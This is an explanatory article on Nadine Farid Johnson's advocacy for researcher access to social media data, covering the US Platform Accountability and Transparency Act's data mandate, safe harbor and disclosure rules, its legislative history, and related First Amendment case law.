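# Nadine Farid Johnson on researcher access to platform data: the US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

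## Why does Nadine Farid Johnson want the law to protect research on platforms?

Researcher access to platform data means that people outside a company such as Meta or X can obtain its data to study how its service affects users and public debate. In the United States, this access mostly depends on the companies' goodwill. The European Union made some access compulsory in its Digital Services Act of 2022. A bill before the US Senate, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), would create a similar duty and also protect researchers and journalists who gather platform data themselves.

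Nadine Farid Johnson, a lawyer and former US diplomat, has advocated for PATA in two jobs. When three senators published the first draft in December 2021, she was Washington director of PEN America, a writers' and free-expression group. Her earlier career included law teaching and time at the ACLU of Kansas and Google. She is now policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates and does research on freedom of speech and the press in the digital age. She was the first person to hold that post, according to the Institute's *Nadine Farid Johnson Joins Knight Institute as Inaugural Policy Director*. The Institute is separate from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, though she sat on the expert group behind the latter's *Better Access* (2025), a report on public platform data.

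She argues that the public needs independent knowledge of how platforms work, and that the people who could supply it risk a lawsuit or even prosecution if they try.

### What outsiders cannot see

Two people who open the same app see different things because ranking algorithms assemble each feed separately. The company holds the records of who saw what, so outside researchers have to work out what users saw, mainly in three ways. They can collect public posts with a program (scraping), ask volunteers to donate what appears on their screens, or set up research accounts that imitate different kinds of user. The news outlet The Markup, for instance, paid Facebook users to run a custom browser and used the results to show that Facebook kept recommending political groups after promising to stop.

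Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid scraping and research accounts. Facebook's terms ban both and purport to bind people who have closed their accounts. In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, Farid Johnson (2026) told a Senate committee that such terms generally prohibit the tools needed to study platforms at scale.

The other option is to ask the companies for data, but they have become less willing to share it. In February 2023 Twitter, now X, told academics that it would end free use of its API, the interface through which a program requests data. The most important research tool built on it had supplied about 10 million tweets a month. After that and other restrictions, researchers canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform, according to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2023). The Knight First Amendment Institute had joined more than 83 organizations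 in asking Twitter to keep the service free, according to the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*.

Meta then shut down CrowdTangle, a free tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, on August 14, 2024. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) directs researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Meta considers the library more comprehensive, as NPR's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reported, but researchers must apply to use it. Meta admits academics and nonprofits, which excludes most newsrooms, according to Coast Reporter's *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists*. A civic technology group in Iraq had ten employees using CrowdTangle but won approval for only one to use the library,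 according to Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box*. Meta's claim that the library is more comprehensive could be true even if far fewer people can use it.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. A British taskforce took evidence for a year and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, September 2026).

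### Three remedies

"Access" can refer to different laws. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Facebook?*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in October 2021, asked Congress for three of them. The essay appears in the Institute's collected statements on the subject, *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research*.

| Remedy | What the law would do | Who benefits directly |
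|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Bar lawsuits and prosecutions over data collection that meets set conditions | Anyone whose project meets the conditions |
| Access mandate | Oblige platforms to give specified data they hold to vetted researchers | Researchers who pass the vetting |
| Public disclosure | Oblige platforms to publish specified information, such as the ads they run and how advertisers targeted them | Everyone |

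A safe harbor removes a legal threat from people who collect data themselves, but it doesn't require platforms to provide any. It therefore helps only with data that they can see or that volunteers will share. CrowdTangle, for example, showed engagement with a post (likes, comments and so on) but not reach, the number of people who saw it. Where a platform doesn't display reach, a scraper can't collect it either, so the law would have to require the company to disclose it. The Institute's essay argued for an access mandate because some pressing questions need data that is neither public nor available for users to donate.

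Requiring companies to share data has the opposite weakness, because researchers must rely on data the company prepares. Facebook gave academics a large dataset through a partnership called Social Science One and acknowledged in 2021 that it contained major errors. Researchers at New York University (NYU) found that Facebook's public library of political ads missed tens of thousands of them. Unless researchers can collect some data independently, nobody can check whether a platform has complied. The British taskforce came to a similar view of its three routes (scraping, donation and a statutory intermediary that would pass on platform-held data). Its lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), wrote in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the routes solve different problems and that combining them matters more than choosing between them.

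### From a letter to a draft law

The Knight First Amendment Institute sought protection for research from Facebook before it turned to Congress. In August 2018, more than five years before Farid Johnson became its policy director, the Institute wrote to Facebook on behalf of five journalists and researchers. It asked the company to amend its terms so that public-interest investigations could use scraping and temporary research accounts, provided they protected users' privacy. Facebook conceded that its terms "sometimes get in the way" of such work, but said researchers could find the data through other channels. In June 2019, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling this mostly untrue. After months of talks, Facebook rejected the proposal, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

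That objection has some force. Companies and intelligence services also scrape platforms, and Clearview AI is a well-known case of an outside firm exploiting users' personal information. The next dispute tested whether Facebook would allow a project whose operators it knew by name.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of NYU ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed to consenting volunteers, along with information on how advertisers had targeted them. In October 2020, about two weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that they stop. On August 3, 2021, it disabled their accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. That also cut off their access to Facebook's official tools, CrowdTangle and the interface to the ad library. More than two dozen other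 researchers and journalists who got their data through the project lost access too.

Facebook gave a different account in Clark (2021), *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, a statement by one of its product directors. Clark wrote that the extension evaded detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and other data about people who had never installed it. He added that Facebook had warned the researchers before launch and had offered them a more comprehensive set of ad-targeting data, which they declined. McCoy replied that the "users" in question were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public. The Institute, which was itself involved in the dispute because it represented both researchers, objected that the alternative dataset stopped at election day in 2020 and so couldn't be used to study the weeks before January 6.

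Clark also tied the shutdown to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that had imposed privacy duties on Facebook. The agency rejected that justification within two days. Levine (2021), the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He declined to judge the dispute itself, so the argument over what the extension collected stayed open. But the letter established that Facebook had a choice, which mattered for the Institute's next move because legislation is the remaining route when a company is free to permit such research and refuses.

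In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a white paper, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, by Alex Abdo, the institute's litigation director, and four co-authors. They warned that researchers who scrape platforms could face legal claims under contract law, for breaking the terms of service, and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes access to a computer "without authorization."

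The Supreme Court narrowed that statute in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Under the Court's gates-up-or-down test, a person breaks the law by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them, but not merely by using an open part for a forbidden purpose. In a footnote, the Court left undecided whether a contract term can count as a closed gate. Abdo and colleagues pointed out that a platform might exploit this gap by changing "do not scrape" to "do not enter if you intend to scrape." It is also unclear whether getting past a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests counts as breaking in. Platforms can rewrite their terms whenever they like. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* that Meta reworded its terms in October 2026 after the earlier language had exposed potential legal loopholes.

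The white paper reports that journalists and researchers have altered investigations to stay within the terms, and have sometimes abandoned important projects. It gives examples but doesn't count how many projects were affected. One example is a cease-and-desist letter to Gizmodo over a tool for studying how Facebook suggests friends. A clearer example of a lost study involves Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser extension emptied a user's Facebook feed. Academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland were using it to test how the feed affects people's happiness and time online. Facebook threatened legal action, and Barclay could not risk paying its costs in an English court. The tool became unavailable, and the university could not continue the study.

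In 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers about X, and a majority feared a lawsuit, Sheila Dang of Reuters reported. This later survey is the closest thing to a measurement of that fear. The coalition campaigns for researcher access and counts the Knight First Amendment Institute among its members, so its respondents may well have been more worried than researchers at large. Their fear had some basis, though. The Knight Institute's *Platform Research* notes that X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized it, and that a federal judge dismissed the case.

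### What the safe harbor would require

The white paper ends with a draft bill. It would block both civil claims and criminal liability for collecting platform data, on conditions that answer Facebook's 2018 objection fairly directly:

- The project's purpose must be to inform the general public about matters of public concern, and nobody may use the data for anything else.
- The data must be publicly available, concern advertising, or fall in a further category that the FTC finds would not unduly burden privacy. Posts visible only after logging in can still count as public.
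- The collector must take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy, and must not give the data to a government body or help one carry out surveillance.
- Research accounts must not needlessly mislead other users, and the project must not materially burden the platform's operation.

Protection depends on the project, whoever runs it. The authors chose this partly because people without credentials do much useful work, and partly because a law that defined "journalist" narrowly might itself violate the First Amendment. The drawback is that researchers can't be certain they qualify, because no agency certifies projects in advance. They must judge for themselves and, if a platform sues, prove it in court.

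The proposal would also let platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones, and it does not forbid them to suspend an account. In the Ad Observer case, it would have removed the legal threat behind Facebook's 2020 letter, but it might not have kept Edelson and McCoy on the platform.

Farid Johnson has since applied the same idea to artificial intelligence. In her essay *Responsible AI Regulation: Supporting Independent Researchers*, she presents a paper by 34 authors on flaws in general-purpose AI systems. She writes that outsiders who find such flaws often stay quiet because they lack legal protection, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The paper proposes that AI providers offer safe harbors to people who test their systems, and that a central channel send reports to every affected company. She treats this as an extension of the Institute's work on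 platforms, but her essay is about reporting flaws, and she does not ask for access to social media data in it.

### Her two statements on PATA

Farid Johnson was still at PEN America when the white paper appeared and did not write it. By then she had already welcomed the first PATA draft, which contained the Institute's safe harbor almost word for word. The draft also required platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation approved, and it let the FTC order wider disclosure. In her December 2021 statement, she said PEN America supported "the goals and the core provisions" of the bill. She called it a valuable starting point and asked for hearings to refine it. She did not list the core provisions, but they presumably included the data-sharing duty, which was central to the draft. A colleague quoted alongside her said that researchers need both data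 and protection from legal exposure.

Her statement on the 2025 version, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is narrower and does not mention the mandate. She describes journalists and researchers working under the threat of serious legal liability, and praises the bill for "providing a safe harbor for public interest research while preserving user privacy." The sponsors' release, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), has a different emphasis, describing the data-sharing route first and the safe harbor last. It also quotes her praise, but lists the Knight-Georgetown Institute as an endorser and not her own institute.

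Farid Johnson's change in emphasis between 2021 and 2025 seems to reflect a change of employer rather than a turn against a mandate. She had joined the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had drafted one part of the bill and naturally drew attention to it. Before she arrived, when senators formally introduced PATA in December 2022, the Institute's staff attorney Ramya Krishnan also praised only the safe harbor, in strikingly similar words, a year after the Institute had called for mandated researcher access. The Institute's general position has not narrowed. It called mandatory disclosure "necessary" in its white paper, and on its current policy page, *Platform Accountability and Transparency*, it supports rules that would make companies share more data with the public. In her 2026 testimony, Farid Johnson named researcher access among the conditions Congress could attach to Section 230,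 the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what users post.

Her support for compulsory access in principle is therefore well documented. The evidence that she supports PATA's particular mandate is the 2021 phrase about core provisions and her general praise for the later bill, and she does not defend the mandate's terms in either statement.

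## What would the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act require, and how far has it got?

PATA combines all three remedies: an access mandate, a safe harbor and public disclosures. The mandate has the most elaborate procedure. Suppose a university team wants to test whether a platform's ranking shows teenagers more self-harm content than it shows adults. The team would need the company's own records of individual feeds, which it can't get by scraping.

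The Senate's 2023 *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (S. 1876) sets out how the team would get those records. The current bill, S. 3292, follows the same outline, according to summaries by the legislation trackers PRIA, PolicySoup and BillTrack50.

### From application to publication

The team would first apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US academic research, which would judge the proposal's scientific merit. The project must serve the public interest, study activity on a platform and have no commercial purpose, and the application must name the researchers who would receive the data. An ethics board must also have approved the study, unless the study is exempt from ethics review or not subject to it.

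The NSF, in consultation with the FTC, would then decide which data the platform must supply. The data must be necessary for the project, and the team must have no other way to get it. The request must also be feasible, proportionate and not unduly burdensome for the company. For the self-harm study, the NSF might ask for records of the posts shown to a sample of teenage and adult accounts, along with the ranking system's score for each post.

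The mandate covers only data that the platform already has. The bill does not let the NSF order a company to run an experiment, such as switching off ranking for some teenagers. The team might therefore find a difference between age groups without being able to show that ranking caused it. The team could ask for results from the company's own past experiments, which would help.

Next, the FTC would set privacy and security rules for the project. It could require encryption, a data format that prevents researchers from identifying individuals, and logs of every access or even every keystroke. It would also have to consider making the platform provide a secure room or virtual workspace for the analysis. The platform and the researchers could comment on the rules, and the project could not start until the researchers showed they could follow them. The FTC could make the researchers delete the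 data afterwards, as long as they kept enough information for others to repeat the study with the agencies' approval.

The platform could appeal to the two agencies on three grounds:

- It cannot provide the data.
- Providing the data would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in its users' privacy.
- The FTC's safeguards are not sufficient to protect the data.

A company could not appeal on the grounds that the study was badly designed or likely to embarrass it. Under the bill, neither the company nor a rejected research team could ask a court to review the decision on a project. PRIA reports that S. 3292 also bars judicial review of approval decisions and lets platforms appeal or explain why they can't comply.

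Once the appeals were over, the platform would have to deliver the data. It could cut the team off during the project only if it reasonably believed the researchers were breaking the safeguards, and it would have to notify the FTC, which would review the decision. In the Ad Observer dispute, by contrast, Facebook could disable the researchers' accounts without any agency having to approve or review its reasons.

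If the platform refused to provide the data, the researchers or their university could ask a federal court to order it to comply, or petition the FTC to act. The FTC could treat the refusal as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek penalties. PRIA and BillTrack50 describe FTC enforcement in S. 3292, but neither mentions the researchers' right to sue. If the sponsors have removed that right, researchers who are refused data would depend on the FTC's willingness to take up their case.

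Before the team could publish, the FTC would again be involved, checking every analysis from the project to make sure it exposed no personal information or trade secrets. PolicySoup lists this review among the features of S. 3292. The review raises a First Amendment question and could also cause practical problems. The 2023 bill sets no deadline for it, or for the NSF's original decision. A company might well argue that an explanation of how its ranking treats self-harm posts reveals a trade secret, even though that explanation could be the study's main finding.

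### Who and what the mandate leaves out

The mandate covers services that exist mainly for users to interact with each other's posts and for the company to show them ads. A service must also have had at least 50 million unique monthly users in the United States for most of the past year. The law would therefore not cover a small forum devoted to self-harm, however much it mattered to the team's question.

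Researchers would have to belong to a US university or nonprofit, and could not be affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. A nonprofit newsroom might qualify, but a commercial newspaper or a foreign university would not. Platforms would not have to hand over private messages, biometric information such as fingerprints, or precise location data. If teenagers mostly share self-harm content in private messages, the team would miss it. PRIA gives the same user threshold, eligible institutions and excluded data for S. 3292.

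Two provisions of the 2023 bill would spare researchers from repeating the full procedure for every dataset. Groups of researchers could apply together for a series of projects, and the FTC could order platforms to keep certain data available to qualified researchers, for instance through an API.

### The privacy objection

The teenagers in the self-harm study would be included without having agreed to take part. Under the 2023 bill, platforms would have to tell users what information they must share with researchers, but users could not opt out. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3292*, another tracker's summary, reports that opponents of the current bill worry about misuse of user data. PolicySoup points to the risk that someone could re-identify people in the data, keep it for too long or handle it carelessly. A record showing that a particular 14-year-old lingered over self-harm posts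 could seriously harm that teenager if it leaked, and the bill's three exclusions would not keep it out of the dataset.

The bill tries to protect users by restricting what researchers can do with the data. Researchers may not try to identify anyone or pass the data to a third party, and even a negligent breach of the safeguards could lead to civil or criminal proceedings. BillTrack50 lists the ban on re-identification and the penalties among the provisions of S. 3292. The 2023 text also bars government bodies from seeking the data from researchers, although they could still request it from the platform.

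I think these controls answer much of the objection, because the platform would hold the same sensitive records whether or not the study took place. The extra risk comes from giving more people access, and a secure workspace with access logs would reduce it considerably. But the bill does not require such a workspace. The FTC must choose safeguards that are sufficient for the data involved, with encryption, de-identification and logging listed as options. Users' privacy would therefore depend on how well the FTC chose safeguards for each project, and PolicySoup notes that S. 3292 specifies no level of funding.

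### The safe harbor for independent collection

The team could also start without applying to the NSF. It might create accounts registered to fictitious 15-year-olds and record what the platform recommends to them. The safe harbor in the 2023 bill would protect this kind of work from civil claims and criminal liability. It covers anyone who collects data for a news-gathering or research project, including journalists and people with no institutional affiliation. To qualify, they must collect the data through scraping, data donation or research accounts. They must also meet four conditions that follow the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 white paper and concern the project's public purpose, users' privacy, honesty towards other users and the burden on the platform.

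The FTC would have a year to define the main terms, including what counts as a reasonable privacy measure. The sponsors left out the white paper's explicit ban on giving the data to a government body or helping one with surveillance. The rule that collectors may use the data only to inform the public would probably prevent most voluntary transfers to the government. It would not stop an agency from demanding the data, because the bill's ban on government requests covers only data that platforms hand over under the mandate.

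S. 3292 has a different safe harbor, which PRIA describes as a protection against lawsuits by platforms for journalists and researchers who collect publicly available information. It excludes biometric and genetic data, obscene images, and intimate images that the collector knows are nonconsensual. These exclusions match text that Senator Chris Coons, PATA's lead sponsor, had prepared for another bill some months earlier, so he probably reused it.

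That other bill was the STOP CSAM Act, S. 1829, which deals with the sexual exploitation of children and was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2025. Coons's safe harbor has two versions with identical provisions. Senate draft ELL25412 would have amended the bill itself. Senate draft ELL25413 would have amended an amendment by the bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, presumably so that the safe harbor could survive if the committee adopted Hawley's text.

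The Judiciary drafts differ from the 2023 safe harbor in several ways:

| | S. 1876 (2023) | Judiciary drafts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Bars all civil claims and criminal liability for the collection | Bars lawsuits by platforms and their owners, and declares that the collection is not unauthorized access |
| Services covered | Those with at least 50 million monthly US users | Services that mainly host users' content, whatever their size |
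| Accounts posing as minors | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed |
| Data donated by users | A permitted method | Not listed separately, though browser extensions may collect data |
| Government demands for the data | No protection | Researchers need not give investigators information about an individual |
| Who writes the detailed rules | FTC | Secretary of Commerce |

The declaration about unauthorized access would reduce the uncertainty that *Van Buren* left in the federal anti-hacking law, because platforms could no longer bring a hacking claim against a qualifying project for breaching their terms. The protection against government demands also partly addresses the white paper's concern about surveillance. But the Judiciary drafts would still let users sue researchers who had collected their posts. This protects privacy better than the 2023 text, which would have blocked users' claims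 over the collection too, but it leaves researchers with more legal risk.

PRIA's summary does not make clear whether S. 3292 includes the declaration about unauthorized access, which is directly relevant to the risk of prosecution that concerns Farid Johnson.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the STOP CSAM Act by 22 votes to 0 on June 12, 2025, without adding either draft. The committee's *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2025) lists only one amendment, Hawley's, and no vote on Coons's. The bill reached the full Senate's calendar two weeks later, according to Open States, a legislative database. It was still there in June 2026, according to WTFVote's tracker page, *STOP CSAM Act of 2025*.

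### What platforms would have to publish

The public disclosures would help people who have neither an approved project nor the skills to scrape. Under the U.S. Senate text of 2023, the FTC would have a year to write rules requiring platforms to publish four kinds of information:

- **Widely seen posts.** A searchable collection would show each post's reach and engagement, and how far the platform's algorithms had promoted or restricted it. Where practicable, the data would be less than 24 hours old. Platforms would also have to release representative samples of public posts.
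- **Advertisements.** A public library would show each ad, who paid for it, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Ads would stay there for a year after their last appearance.
- **Ranking systems.** At least twice a year, platforms would describe where they use ranking, which signals matter most and what the system tries to maximize. They would also summarize the measures they use to judge new features or set employees' pay.
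- **Moderation.** Platforms would report how much content broke each of their rules, how they found it, what they did about it and how many people had seen it.

The FTC would decide what counts as widely seen, subject to two minimums. A post would need at least 10,000 viewers to qualify. An account would need at least 25,000 followers, or to reach that many people regularly each month, for its posts to be collected on that basis. PRIA reports the same two figures for S. 3292.

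The thresholds keep most ordinary users out of the collection, but they don't apply to the representative samples. A sample could include a public post by someone with 50 followers if its author had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The FTC could withhold information to protect privacy, and would have to if disclosing it would infringe reasonable expectations of privacy. It could also limit disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or make a platform easier to manipulate.

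For the self-harm study, the moderation figures might show how often users saw posts that broke the platform's rules on self-harm, and the FTC could require a breakdown by demographic group. The figures would not show what any individual teenager's feed contained, so the team would still need the mandate. Platforms would also have to publish data dictionaries, which describe the main datasets they hold, so researchers would no longer have to guess what to ask for in their applications.

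### How the bill has changed

| Version | Date | Sponsors | Who would set data safeguards | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | December 2021 | 3 | A new office inside the FTC | Platforms that failed to comply would lose immunity |
| S. 5339 | December 21, 2022 | 4 | FTC | Included an amendment to the Communications Decency Act |
| S. 1876 | June 8, 2023 | 6 | FTC | No change |
| S. 3292 | December 1, 2025 | 2, then 3 | FTC | No change |

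The 2021 draft was harsher on platforms and open to fewer researchers. According to a section-by-section summary from Senator Chris Coons's office, it would have created a Platform Accountability and Transparency Office within the FTC. Only university researchers could have applied, and the NSF would have had 180 days to set up the process. By 2023 the sponsors had opened the process to nonprofits and given the NSF a year to set it up. The threshold of 50 million users is the same in the 2023 and 2025 bills.

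The biggest change concerns Section 230, which gives companies immunity for users' posts. Under the 2021 draft, a company that refused to share data could have lost that immunity, which might have cost it far more than an FTC penalty. Four senators later introduced S. 5339 without the new FTC office, as announced in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to provide public with transparency* (2022). But the text of that bill, the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, still had a section amending the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute that contains Section 230.

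The 2023 bill has no Section 230 penalty. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* called that year's changes minor, which seems a slight understatement if they included dropping the penalty. S. 3292 doesn't change Section 230 either, according to Modern Action's *Understanding S3292*, a guide for people who want to contact Congress about the bill. Farid Johnson's 2026 suggestion to tie Section 230 to researcher access therefore returned to an idea that PATA's sponsors had abandoned.

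### Where it stands in December 2026

Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced S. 3292 on December 1, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. Coons's office announced the bill on January 7, 2026, and Senator David McCormick became its third sponsor the next day, according to PRIA's record. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but only half as many as S. 1876 had in 2023.

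The referral to committee remains the last recorded action. PolicySoup listed the bill in committee in September 2026, the trackers record no hearing on it, and LegiPlex found no companion bill in the House of Representatives. An earlier version, S. 5339, was introduced less than two weeks before the end of its Congress and went no further than the Senate's health and education committee, according to The Lobby News' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Another, S. 1876, had more than a year and a half left in its Congress but did not become law either.

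The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless both chambers pass S. 3292 before then, on its own or as part of another bill, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

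## Could the United States compel platforms to share data under the First Amendment?

On March 18, 2026, Farid Johnson testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, where PATA is pending. The hearing marked 30 years of Section 230, which gives platforms immunity that some in Congress want to end. She opposed repeal and asked for new duties on platforms instead.

### Why she would keep Section 230

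Two court decisions in the 1990s implied that the more an online service moderated its users' posts, the more exposed it was to lawsuits over them. Section 230 removed that risk. Farid Johnson argued that repealing it would do little about hateful or misleading posts, because the First Amendment protects most of them. Repeal would mainly suppress accusations of wrongdoing. A platform can't check at scale whether a post accusing an official of taking bribes is true, so without immunity it would probably delete the post to avoid a defamation claim. She added that companies can already be liable for harmful design choices that express nothing, such as a Snapchat filter that allegedly encouraged fast driving.

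She asked Congress for a safe harbor for journalists and researchers, limits on the personal data that platforms collect and sell, and interoperability, which would let users take their data and contacts to a rival service. If Congress does amend Section 230, she said, it should make the immunity conditional on duties like these. She preferred that Congress enact the duties directly, because they would also cover companies and situations that Section 230 doesn't. But she saw some logic in asking more of companies that Section 230 had helped grow so large.

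On transparency, she asked for the safe harbor. She mentioned "researcher access" later, in a list of possible conditions, without defining it. The phrase could mean that platforms must hand over data, or only that they must stop threatening people who collect it. A duty to hand over data is much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment.

### How disclosure can burden speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It recognized that a platform engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to show in its feeds and in what order. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Farid Johnson cited the decision with approval in her testimony.

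A duty to share data could influence what a platform publishes without dictating it. The law professor Eric Goldman called this "censorship-by-transparency" in a brief to the Court. According to Goldman (2023), publishers who must reveal how they make editorial decisions will change those decisions to please regulators. Suppose a study shows that a platform often recommends posts against vaccination. Officials can't ban those posts, but they could threaten the company with investigations until it demotes them.

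*U.S. Senate Introduces Mandatory Reporting and Disclosure Law for Social Media Platforms* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2024) applies this concern to PATA (S. 1876). It argues that the bill would compel platforms to speak about their editorial practices and would give the government too much control over who examines them. Federal agencies would decide who counts as a researcher and which projects go ahead. They could approve a politically friendly group's study, and officials could then use the results to press a platform to remove lawful posts. The article recommends voluntary industry standards instead.

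Some of this is overstated. According to the article, nothing would prevent researchers from volunteering the data to the government, but the bill forbids them to pass it to third parties. The U.S. Senate text also bars the NSF from rejecting an application because of the researcher's political affiliation. And officials could misuse a study based on scraped data in the same way. The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of projects, because an agency could favor studies of one political complaint about platforms over another without considering the applicants' political affiliation. Voluntary standards would avoid that problem, but Facebook's refusal to amend its terms and Meta's closure of CrowdTangle suggest that such standards would not secure much access.

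### The tests courts might apply

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny often applies to laws that don't single out particular subjects or opinions. It requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

Companies that challenge disclosure laws usually want courts to apply strict scrutiny, while states prefer the more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to mention that clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

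Before Farid Johnson's testimony, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Moody* that *Zauderer* can cover disclosures about moderation if courts treat it as a sliding scale (Wilkens, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023, *Brief of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University*). On that scale, the more a law burdens speech, the stronger the government's justification must be.

The brief applied this approach to the two states' rules about explaining moderation decisions to users. Florida required a "thorough rationale" whenever a platform restricted or labeled a post, with damages of up to $100,000 per violation. Facebook alone had put warning labels on 180 million pieces of content about the US elections between March and October 2020. Texas required a reason only when a platform removed a post, and the Institute understood that software could supply it. The brief concluded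 that Florida's rule was unconstitutional and Texas's was valid. It noted that platforms already sent similar automated notices in Europe and had not complained to the Court of any chilling effect there.

So the Institute doesn't think a law is constitutional just because it promotes transparency. Its executive director, Jameel Jaffer, took a similar position at a Harvard debate that year, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Experts Debate Social Media and the First Amendment*. He wanted courts to leave room for transparency laws but did not claim that every such law was constitutional.

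The Supreme Court gave this approach some support in its decision. It cited *Zauderer* and told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. It did not explain when a burden becomes undue, or whether the same test governs other kinds of disclosure.

### What courts have done since

Two months after *Moody*, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made large social media companies report on their moderation twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how a company defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts it had flagged in each. Writing for the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) applied strict scrutiny and found that these requirements would probably fail it.

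The appeals court based its reasoning on the opinions the reports would reveal. Whether a company regards posts about election fraud as misinformation is an opinion on a disputed subject, according to a passage of the ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Writing that opinion into a moderation policy doesn't make it commercial speech. California later settled and accepted a permanent injunction against the reporting provisions, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act Impinges Free Speech*. But the court left open whether a state could require companies to disclose their terms and describe how they enforce them, without asking about particular categories.

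New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, and X sued again, calling the law's reporting provisions "a carbon copy" of California's. This time X lost. On August 26, 2026, Judge John Cronan dismissed the case and barred X from amending its complaint (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech*). Cronan compared the reports to calorie counts, which are facts even though Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie food than a salad chain does.

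The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Cronan's is a trial court decision from Manhattan. The California decision has more authority because it came from an appeals court and binds federal trial courts in the state where Meta and Google are based.

A third case has weakened the *Harvard Law Review* article's argument. The article relied on a 2023 ruling that blocked New York's Hateful Conduct Law, which requires sites to publish a policy on hateful content. In August 2025 a federal appeals court suggested that the law might be valid if it were "truly agnostic about the substance" of that policy, according to the Reporters Committee's *Volokh v. James*. New York's highest court then read the law narrowly, which will probably save it, as Mann and Polster (2026) explain in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct*.

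These cases suggest that a disclosure law is safer when it lets companies describe their own rules than when the government picks the controversial subjects they must address. That is fairly good news for PATA's public disclosures, though some are more exposed than others:

| What platforms would publish | Closest dispute | How PATA compares |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation figures | California's reporting law | PATA asks about violations of the platform's own rules and has no list of political topics |
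| A library of ads | A Maryland law on online political ads, which an appeals court found probably unconstitutional in 2019 | PATA covers all ads, and the Maryland challenge came from newspapers |
| How ranking works and what it aims for | A pending-law challenge in Minnesota, where the state requires disclosures about algorithms | PATA asks about the ordering of posts, which *Moody* treats as expression |

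The trade group NetChoice, which brought the Minnesota case, argues that the state "weaponizes transparency" to make companies adopt the government's preferences, according to MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*. The Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* reported that Minnesota's attorney general replied that companies had been secretly testing addictive algorithms on residents. PATA's rules on ranking would probably face the same challenge.

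### Does the case for a safe harbor extend to a mandate?

None of these disputes concerned a duty to give internal records to approved researchers. In some ways that duty is easier to defend than a duty to publish a report, because the platform would not have to write a statement or address the public, and a log of which posts appeared in a feed is purely factual.

But *Zauderer* may not apply to the data-sharing mandate. The Institute's brief relied on the contract between a platform and its users. When a platform explains why it removed a post, it tells the author how it applied terms that both had accepted. A researcher who wants records of thousands of strangers' feeds has no such contract, and the records aren't information for customers about the service. The Institute would need another argument for applying the lenient test to the mandate. If that argument failed, the government could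 still defend the mandate under intermediate scrutiny, since the bill doesn't single out any subject or opinion.

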